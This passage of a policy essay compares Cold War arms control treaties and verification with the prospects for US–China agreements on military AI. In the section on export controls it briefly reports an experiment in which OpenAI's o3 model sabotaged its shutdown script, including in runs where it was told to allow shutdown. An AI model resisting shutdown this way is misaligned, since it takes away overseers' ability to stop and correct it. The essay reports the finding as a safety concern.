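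Schelling criticized the same failure in 1985. According to Cameron, he complained that negotiators had argued over the number of weapons and neglected the number of warheads per target, their accuracy and their speed of delivery, all of which did more than the number of weapons to make a first strike feasible.

Later negotiators partly solved the problem with counting rules. Under SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs counted as having them, even if it carried only one warhead. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

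This is the closest Cold War case to military AI. The improvement was hard to see from outside, the country ahead wanted to use its lead, and the country behind would not accept a freeze that kept it second. Negotiators on AI would have a harder job in one respect, because missile tests take place in the open, while a developer can test a new model inside a data centre.

### Inspectors on the ground

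The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection for most of the Cold War because it regarded inspectors as spies. It accepted inspection under Gorbachev, so the treaties of 1987 to 1991 could limit things that satellites could not count.

The INF Treaty dealt with intermediate-range nuclear forces in Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. West European governments feared that an American president would not risk American cities to retaliate for an SS-20 attack. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy American missiles in Europe while offering talks. The first Pershing II missiles arrived in 1983 and could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes.

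Both sides gave up the whole class in the 1987 treaty, including versions with conventional warheads. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, but its missiles could not reach the United States, and in return it removed a threat to its command centres. A complete ban was also easier to verify than a ceiling, because an inspector who finds a single banned missile has found a violation, while finding one missile under a limit of 100 reveals very little.

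Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and visited bases at short notice. American inspectors also permanently monitored the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, because the plant still made a legal long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans had originally asked for much broader access, but they scaled back their demands once Gorbachev seemed willing to grant it, because they did not want Soviet inspectors choosing which American defence plants to visit.

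START I, signed in 1991, applied similar methods to the long-range weapons that SALT had only capped. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The Americans most feared the heavy Soviet missiles, and the treaty halved them to 154, with 1,540 warheads. The Soviet Union got limits on American submarine missiles and bombers. The two sides also exchanged recordings of the data their missiles sent back during test flights, which helped each check how many warheads the other's missiles could carry. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, but Russia and the United States completed the reductions in 2001.

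The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe came closest to Jervis's idea of restricting offensive weapons. NATO had long feared a sudden armoured invasion. In 1989 the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact reported that it had almost 60,000 tanks and NATO had about 30,000. The 1990 treaty set the same ceilings for each bloc between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains: 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. An army needs these weapons in large numbers to seize territory quickly. The parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 of them and checked one another through annual data exchanges and inspections.

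Equal ceilings meant that the Soviet bloc gave up far more than NATO. Gorbachev accepted this because the army was a heavy economic burden and he wanted better relations with the West. He had already announced large cuts of his own, and the revolutions of 1989 were forcing Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe in any case. In return, the Soviet Union got limits on NATO and, in the parallel talks on German unification, a promise that a united Germany would have no more than 370,000 troops. Even so, before the treaty was signed, the Soviet military moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where its limits would not apply.

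### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, had no inspection system. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so a violation depends partly on what the owner intends. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The United States accepted a treaty without inspections because it thought it had little to lose. In 1969, Nixon had ended the American programme to make biological weapons, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A ban might also keep a cheap weapon of mass destruction away from poorer states.

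The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme in secret. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organization, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

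Detection therefore took about sixteen years. In the model from the previous section, the more patient government kept the agreement only if it expected its rival to catch a violation within six periods. If a period is a year, a punishment sixteen years away has a weight of 0.9^16, or about 0.19, which is below the 0.5 that restraint required. In reality, there was no arms race to fear, because the United States did not restart its own programme. Lamberth and Scharre may be right that states usually comply because they fear retaliation in kind, but the United States had publicly given up that kind of retaliation.

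Inspectors would have had trouble identifying biological weapons programs even if the convention had provided for inspections. Daley cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts biotechnology with missile silos, which are fixed in place and easy to recognize. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building that houses it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 amid disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. The convention remains in force with more than 180 members, but a treaty can last a long time without stopping a determined violator.

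### Why the treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after six months' notice. George W. Bush argued that the main danger now came from terrorists and from states such as North Korea and Iran, which might one day have a few long-range missiles. A missile defence too small to stop Russia's arsenal could still be useful against theirs. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, and so kept its right to put MIRVs on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal.

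The INF Treaty ended after a violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden ground-launched cruise missile. American officials later said they thought Russia had disguised the missile by testing it first at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then at short range from a mobile launcher. Routine inspections had stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, so intelligence agencies had to piece together the evidence. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with launchers at its missile defence sites in Europe. Trump also objected that China had never joined and was free to build such missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a missile of the forbidden type within three weeks.

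New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but did not withdraw, citing Western military support for Ukraine (The Moscow Times, *US and Russia shrug as landmark nuclear treaty expires*, 2026). The next month Russia stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, according to a senior diplomat (Isachenkov, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, 2023). The treaty allowed only one extension, which Joe Biden had used in 2021, so a new limit required a new deal. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for another year. Trump at first called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said Russia was grossly violating it, DW reported.

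All these endings involved countries outside the treaty. American officials wanted to defend against North Korea and Iran in 2002 and to answer China's missiles in 2019. In 2026 they again cited China, while Russia pointed to Britain and France. Outside countries also make it hard to calculate equal limits. Suppose the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, Britain and France combined. Both demands could be met only if China, Britain and France had no warheads. Neither government has demanded this much, but each wants the other's partners included in the total.

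### What limits remain in December 2026

No treaty has replaced New START, and none is being negotiated. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) describes the closest thing to progress, a meeting of Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. The three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

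Only Russia has an informal limit. Sergei Lavrov, its foreign minister, said on 11 February that Russia would respect New START's old ceilings as long as the United States did not exceed them. Russian and American representatives had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin confirmed the talks, but American officials did not (Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In November Russia and its allies said they regretted that nobody had put Russia's proposal to preserve the treaty's limits into effect (Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026)). Without inspections or data exchange, each government has only its own intelligence on what the other deploys.

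Informal limits have held before. When the SALT I Interim Agreement expired in 1977, Washington and Moscow said they would keep observing it, and they largely observed the unratified SALT II until 1986. START I's limits and inspections lapsed in December 2009, and New START did not replace them until February 2011, although a looser treaty signed in 2002 stayed in force. But throughout these periods, the two governments were negotiating a replacement or had already signed one. A government that expects a new treaty soon has a reason not to put it at risk by building more weapons, and that reason is much weaker now.

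The present gap also makes breakout possible, meaning a rapid move beyond the old limits before the other side can respond. Both countries store warheads that they could load onto existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators in February that Russia might load its warheads faster if the United States began to expand. Three days later Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, pointed to America's stored weapons as an option for the president. He called Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and wanted any new treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal.

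China has little reason to join nuclear arms control talks. It has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have over 5,000 each, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An equal ceiling would be far above China's present arsenal, and a freeze would keep that arsenal permanently smaller than the other two. China's disarmament ambassador said in February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage. Russia seems to be losing interest too. According to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026), Lavrov told the Doha Forum on 5 December that a return to the old accords would hardly be useful, and said Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes the more modest step of having all five countries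 freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

### Conditions for a lasting agreement

The agreements that lasted and that both sides mostly kept rarely required either side to give up a weapon it badly needed. The test ban left underground testing legal, and the ABM Treaty restricted defences that could not have stopped a full attack. Whether an agreement met this condition depended more on technology than on good relations. The ABM Treaty survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space and the end of the Soviet Union. It ended when a small missile defence system began to look useful against countries other than Russia.

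Large nuclear arsenals also made cheating less dangerous. A side with thousands of warheads could still retaliate after discovering that the other side had a hundred illegal ones. Verification therefore only had to catch a violation before it could change the outcome of a war. That reasoning applies only to technologies in which advantages accumulate slowly.

Whether a government will let inspectors in is a much more political question. In the summer of 1963, governments found a treaty they could sign by changing what it covered, although seismographs had not improved dramatically since the spring. The Soviet Union agreed to missile factory inspections in 1987 under a different leader, although the factories were no easier to inspect than in 1977. An AI agreement that relied on national technical means would need less goodwill than one that required visits to data centres.

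It is harder to judge whether agreements require parity. The Soviet Union put off serious talks on long-range weapons until late in the Johnson administration, when it was catching up, and a country that is far behind will seldom agree to stay there. But the United States was well ahead when the two countries signed the test ban, so parity does not seem to be necessary for a narrow agreement. Where parity did matter, it came from years of Soviet missile building, and diplomats could not have created it through negotiation.

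Of the conditions behind the Cold War treaties, the existence of only two superpowers is the least likely to return. The two governments could settle most questions between themselves and expect their allies to follow, however reluctantly. Cameron argues that they used arms control partly to preserve this arrangement, and that the search for stable deterrence cannot by itself explain the treaties. His argument fits the reasons governments signed, which included Berlin, Vietnam and Gorbachev's reforms. It is less clear whether such political motives explain why treaties lasted. The test ban and the ABM Treaty long outlived the crises that produced them, whereas the treaty on conventional forces depended on a balance between two blocs, one of which dissolved before the treaty took effect. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, after NATO had expanded eastward and NATO members had declined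 to ratify a revised version until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova.

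## The case against any arms control for AI

Some analysts think the Cold War treaties did the United States more harm than good, and that a treaty on AI would be worse. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to join an agreement only if it can gain an advantage by doing so. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools away from its rivals.

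According to a note at the end of the essay, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section on the current state of AI, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. Some of that section's claims are flawed. It says the American and Chinese policy statements of July 2025 both made the mistake of treating AI as a class of weapon that a treaty could count and cap. But by the essay's own account, Washington wanted to win a race and Beijing wanted international cooperation and shared technology, so neither was proposing a cap. The section also credits Anthropic's Mythos Preview with finding thousands of unknown software flaws, while according to a footnote, independent reviewers had sorted through about 198 by hand. These errors don't undermine the essay's main arguments, but its figures need to be treated with care.

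### A technology that inspectors cannot count

Dodge and Hochberg make the common objection that AI is a general-purpose technology that inspectors cannot count. They also argue that states are really competing over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, electricity and engineers, which no arms treaty has ever tried to limit. They think nobody could verify such limits.

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, and some of the technology and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. Opponents of AI arms control warn that the same could happen if an agreement offered China civilian technology in return for restraint.

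This argument counts against limits on capability, but much less against rules of conduct. A rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch governs a decision, so it applies whichever model the armed forces use. The argument is also weaker against capability limits than it seems, because Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on controlling chips and chip-making machines. If a government can track those well enough to deny them to China, then at least some parts of AI can be counted.

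### Gray's paradox

Dodge and Hochberg also believe that limits on weapons treat a symptom. They argue that the United States and China want different world orders, and that each builds the weapons its aims require. They take this from the strategist Colin Gray. In a passage quoted by Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, Gray wrote that the hostility that creates the need for arms control is "the very reason why arms control must fail". Gray (1992), in *House of cards*, argued that the more reason two states have to fight, the less willing they are to accept limits that matter. He concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant", since friendly states would accept such limits but don't need them.

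Good evidence supports part of this. The deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending. Harold Brown, who was defense secretary when the United States signed SALT II, agreed that political relations drove arms control "much more than the other way around". According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), once relations had improved, many former supporters of binding treaties decided that voluntary projects would reduce nuclear dangers faster.

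Agreements between enemies are harder for Gray to explain. The superpowers signed the test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and they signed SALT I while the United States was fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. Gray could reply that these agreements were unimportant, and the test ban did have little effect on the superpowers' own arsenals. But the ABM Treaty is hard to call unimportant. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, blames it for a deep reduction in American work on missile defence. If she is right, two enemies signed an agreement that mattered a great deal, which Gray's paradox rules out. Her complaint is that arms control can be possible, important and bad for the United States, which is a different claim from Gray's and easier to defend.

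The paradox is also compatible with almost any evidence. When enemies sign a treaty, a believer can say either that it was unimportant or that the signatories were no longer really enemies. To predict anything about the United States and China, Gray's followers would need a measure of hostility that doesn't depend on whether the two have signed anything.

A related argument is that restraint by one side does not lead the other to hold back. Gray rejected the popular idea that American weapons programmes caused the Soviet ones, and Brown said of the Soviet Union in 1979 that "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". Dodge adds that the United States stopped nuclear tests and delayed new weapons after the Cold War, and China expanded its arsenal anyway. This is a strong case against going first and hoping that others follow, but an agreement is different because each side's restraint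 depends on the other's.

The record supports a narrow version of the paradox, in which an agreement will rarely make friends of enemies and a state will rarely give up a weapon it thinks its aims require. Taken literally, the paradox rules out every agreement between serious rivals, even a hotline, yet two governments that disagree about Taiwan can both want to avoid a war that starts with a software error. Sibylle Bauer, who discusses the paradox in a study of conventional arms control, considers arms control still arguably useful, perhaps because its role has changed and expanded.

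### When only one side obeys

The argument about cheating is more troubling. Dodge and Hochberg expect that a treaty would in effect bind only the United States, because American law would hold the government and its companies to it, while the Chinese Communist Party would decide whether anyone in China obeyed it.

Dodge does not think better detection would solve this problem. After the First World War, the Allies had almost unlimited access to Germany for several years, yet Germany broke the rules and went unpunished. In the 1930s it announced the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons and built it at 41,700. The cruiser Admiral Hipper was almost 50 percent heavier than its official 10,000 tons. By then British officials had their own naval agreement to defend, and they explained the evidence away. They began to grasp the scale of the deception only after sinking the Bismarck and questioning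 the survivors. More generally, Dodge argues that a government that has presented a treaty to voters as a success has to admit failure before it can punish a violation.

She finds the same pattern in New START. Before the Senate approved the treaty, the State Department argued that Russia would hesitate to cheat because the United States could load many extra warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Russia later blocked inspections and then suspended its participation, and the United States did not add warheads in response.

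One reply is that a democracy can leave a treaty, as the United States left the ABM and INF treaties, though it took five years to leave the INF Treaty after publicly accusing Russia of breaking it. Soviet officials also did not see the United States as scrupulous. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet memorandum of November 1987, complained that the United States had put a large new radar into service in Greenland, outside US territory.

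Secret cheating is a danger for any agreement where it would give a government an advantage. That includes a ceiling on AI capability and a ban on autonomous weapons, which an army could break by installing the forbidden software just before a war. Secret cheating matters much less for a hotline or a procedure for collisions at sea, because a government that ignored one would be seen doing so and would gain little.

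### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, is a good test of the cheating argument because both sides' internal papers are now public. The ABM Treaty allowed new large early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. A radar in the interior could help guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and looked out over 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

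The Soviet Union seems to have chosen an illegal site for the Krasnoyarsk radar to save money. According to Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on the memoir of two former Soviet arms control experts, a legal site in the far north would have had brutal weather and no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff therefore chose a more convenient place inland and prepared a cover story about tracking objects in space. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that the CIA worked most of this out in a secret report of June 1986. Twenty US senators still wrote in 1988 that the radar was probably there to manage a missile defence. Dodge wants Washington to ask how a violation serves the violator's hostile aims, but states sometimes violate treaties for mundane reasons such as cost.

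The United States discovered the radar in 1983 and formally declared it a violation in 1985. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms expert, conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty (Katayev 1986). In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of the US Congress to the site, where the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs. Mikhail Gorbachev then offered to stop construction for a year. US Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the United States would accept only the radar's dismantling.

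The United States never planned a military response. In July 1988, Colin Powell sent Ronald Reagan a memorandum, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, enclosing a staff paper that noted no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty. The staff suggested refusing to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. At talks in Geneva that August, the United States declared new nuclear agreements "impossible" while the radar stood (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to take it down without conditions, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation. Dismantling was under way by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

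Dodge gives the credit to political change in Moscow and very little to American pressure. Gorbachev's reforms were surely necessary, but he had been in power for more than a year when Katayev wrote his note, and his government took almost three more years to admit the truth. During that time, Soviet officials tried to trade the radar for concessions. Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that dismantling the radar would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to an agreement on strategic arms, which Washington had been withholding. The pressure seems to have worked because Gorbachev wanted that agreement. When Russia violated the INF Treaty a generation later, the United States had nothing to withhold that Vladimir Putin wanted as much, and Russia never corrected the violation.

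Authoritarian governments do sometimes reverse a violation, and the threat of losing a future agreement can help persuade them. But seven years passed between the radar's discovery and its dismantling. The delay did little harm because the radar was thirty storeys high, took years to build and never went into operation. A hidden AI programme that gave its owner an advantage within months would leave no time for this kind of diplomacy.

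### Slowing the leader

Dodge and Hochberg believe China wants limits because it is behind, especially in the most capable models and the hardware to run them. China would catch up if it sped up while everyone else slowed down.

Whether a limit helps the country that is behind depends on the kind of limit. Suppose AI capability could be measured on a single scale, with the United States at 100 and gaining 10 points a year, and China at 90 and gaining 8.

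| Arrangement | American lead after two years |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 14 |
| Freeze that both countries keep | 10 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 0 |
| Freeze that only the United States keeps | −6 |

If both sides kept a freeze, the United States would give up only the 4 points by which its lead would have grown. An equal ceiling would let China catch up in fifteen months. A freeze that China secretly broke would be worse still, because China would overtake the United States. Most of the danger therefore comes from equal ceilings and cheating, and the leading country can refuse an equal ceiling. A country that is behind may also resist a freeze, as the Soviet Union did over multiple warheads in 1970.

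In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to share technology and develop common rules. This only partly fits the argument that arms control would slow the leader, because the organization might help a country that is behind but would not require any country to accept a limit. The argument also does not apply to agreements that slow nobody, such as agreements to give notice of military exercises with uncrewed ships.

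### Denying chips instead of signing a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg propose strict export controls instead of a treaty. The controls would cover everything that goes into advanced AI: chips, chip-making tools, designs, software, cloud computing and skilled people. The United States and its allies control many of these and can restrict them without China's consent. The main attraction of export controls is that they do not depend on a rival keeping an agreement.

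China can still get around export controls, and the essay gives examples. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg use these cases to argue that nobody could enforce an AI treaty. But the same smuggling and cloud access also weaken export controls, which a government has to enforce without help from the country it is trying to restrict.

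Denial also gives China a reason to do without American technology. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes software that a Chinese research institute released to help AI write efficient code for Huawei's chips. Such software matters more to Chinese developers because export controls restrict their alternatives. Dodge and Hochberg accept that the West's advantage will fade, and put the "half-life" of its control over key inputs at five to ten years, without saying which of their four cited works gives the figure. Two of the four date from 2022, so part of that time may already have passed. With a half-life in that range, only a quarter to a half of the advantage would remain after a decade. A government that expects its bargaining position to weaken has some reason to bargain early.

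Export controls also do not make a country's own AI safe. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that it is "incredibly important" to control the spread of advanced AI. But keeping chips from China would not stop an American model from behaving this way, and the two governments might share that danger.

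Export controls conflict with a treaty limiting AI capability, since a country could hardly ask its rival to accept a joint ceiling on fair terms while denying it chips. But they are compatible with most other agreements. The United States restricted high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War while signing arms treaties with Moscow.

### The American policy of speed

Official American policy resembles Dodge and Hochberg's advice. On 9 January the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a memorandum setting out a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, but the term usually means how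 closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

The orders require that the armed forces have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in law, and AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Seven projects are to lead the effort, including Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Open Arsenal, which aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

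The policy has since accelerated. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. A memorandum of 30 November requires the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth is to delegate whatever powers he already has. Donald Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's new website names only two officials and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven targeting system.

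Oversight has not kept up with the Pentagon's ambitions for AI. By February, the office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Peter Quaranto's essay for the Kroc Institute cites a study of war games in which AI-supported decisions tended towards aggressive escalation. If that tendency carries over to real crises, an army that fields each new model within a month has little time to detect it. Speed is a reason to reject limits that would delay new models, but not to reject a hotline or a rule about who may launch nuclear weapons.

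The administration has been less strict than Dodge and Hochberg. In September it agreed with China to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, and Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at the same time (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding is too vague to restrain much, but the two governments reached it during the race that was supposed to make agreement impossible.

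## The case for small steps between the United States and China

Supporters of small steps accept that the United States and China will keep competing over military AI. They want the two governments to agree on ways to avoid a war that neither wants, without asking either country to give up a weapon or slow its research. Suppose a Chinese uncrewed boat rams an American destroyer. The captain cannot tell whether a Chinese officer ordered the attack, the boat's software failed or a hacker took control, and may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. Agreed rules for such boats, and someone to call when one behaved unexpectedly, would give the captain a better basis for deciding.

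Steps like these easily pass the test of mutual security because they leave each side's forces as strong as before. A government that signs and later finds its rival was insincere has lost very little. The two best-known examples date from the Cold War.

### How the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took the Americans nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. He had a later one read out on Moscow radio to save time. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began working on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so leaders had time to think and translators could work from an exact text. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as a backup. Operators sent test messages around the clock so that they could find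 any faults before a crisis.

Leaders first used the hotline seriously during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, which they said they had mistaken for an Egyptian one, and the US fleet in the Mediterranean sent aircraft to help. Soviet ships nearby could see the planes flying toward the fighting, so Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the US had sent them.

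Leaders could still lie over the hotline. When Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev, whose troops had just killed the head of the Afghan government, replied that the government had asked for help.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, and their crews tested each other's nerve. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Under the 1972 agreement, a ship watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, though it set no minimum distance. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships to simulate attacks, or shine searchlights at their bridges. They had to signal their intentions, and each government had to warn mariners before dangerous exercises.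 After an incident, the navies compared accounts through their attachés, and officers met every year to review the cases. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right of passage.

Neither the hotline nor the rule against aiming guns at another ship required the two sides to have equal forces. The rule works the same way for a fleet of ten ships or five hundred. Neither measure needed inspectors, because the crew of the targeted ship saw any violation as it happened, and a government that got no answer on the hotline knew it at once.

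### Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft

The United States and China already have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. In 2014 their navies joined a regional code for unplanned encounters at sea, and the two governments also agreed on bilateral rules. But the rules assume a crew that can hear and answer a radio call. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines as an American ship was about to collect it. The American ship radioed for the drone's return, and China gave it back five days later. Seizing a crewed submarine would have been close to an act of war, but nobody had settled how serious it was to seize a drone.

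Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states extend the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous craft, and Lamberth and Scharre took up the idea in 2023. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested keeping autonomous systems out of some contested areas, where two machines might react to each other in unforeseen ways. Rules could set how close an uncrewed boat may come to a foreign warship, whether it must broadcast that nobody is aboard, and what it must do when warned off. Crews on other ships could see whether the boat followed the rules without knowing anything about its software.

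Uncrewed craft pose a new problem because a fault in a program may recur on every boat that runs it and cannot be disciplined away, as a captain's misconduct might be. The annual reviews would therefore need engineers as well as admirals. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren call for a standing forum that draws on lessons from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

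### What the two governments have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The meeting went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that this was because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

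According to the White House record of their meeting in Peru in November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That is still the clearest written commitment between the two countries on military AI. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it still allows AI to analyse warnings of an attack, suggest targets or help carry an order to the missile crews.

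The talks then lapsed. When Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and no further talks followed, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. The company shared the model with selected organizations so they could fix flaws in their software, but none was Chinese.

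At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state groups, which the ministry's brief statement did not mention.

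The Chinese commerce ministry said that the two countries held a first conversation on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results. The seventh item in the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) is an agreement to set up an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents.

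The American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical. Washington promised the next exchange "by" November, and Beijing "in" November. The passages on the channel do not define what counts as an incident. The Chinese list also has a postscript that may matter more to the armed forces, in which the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

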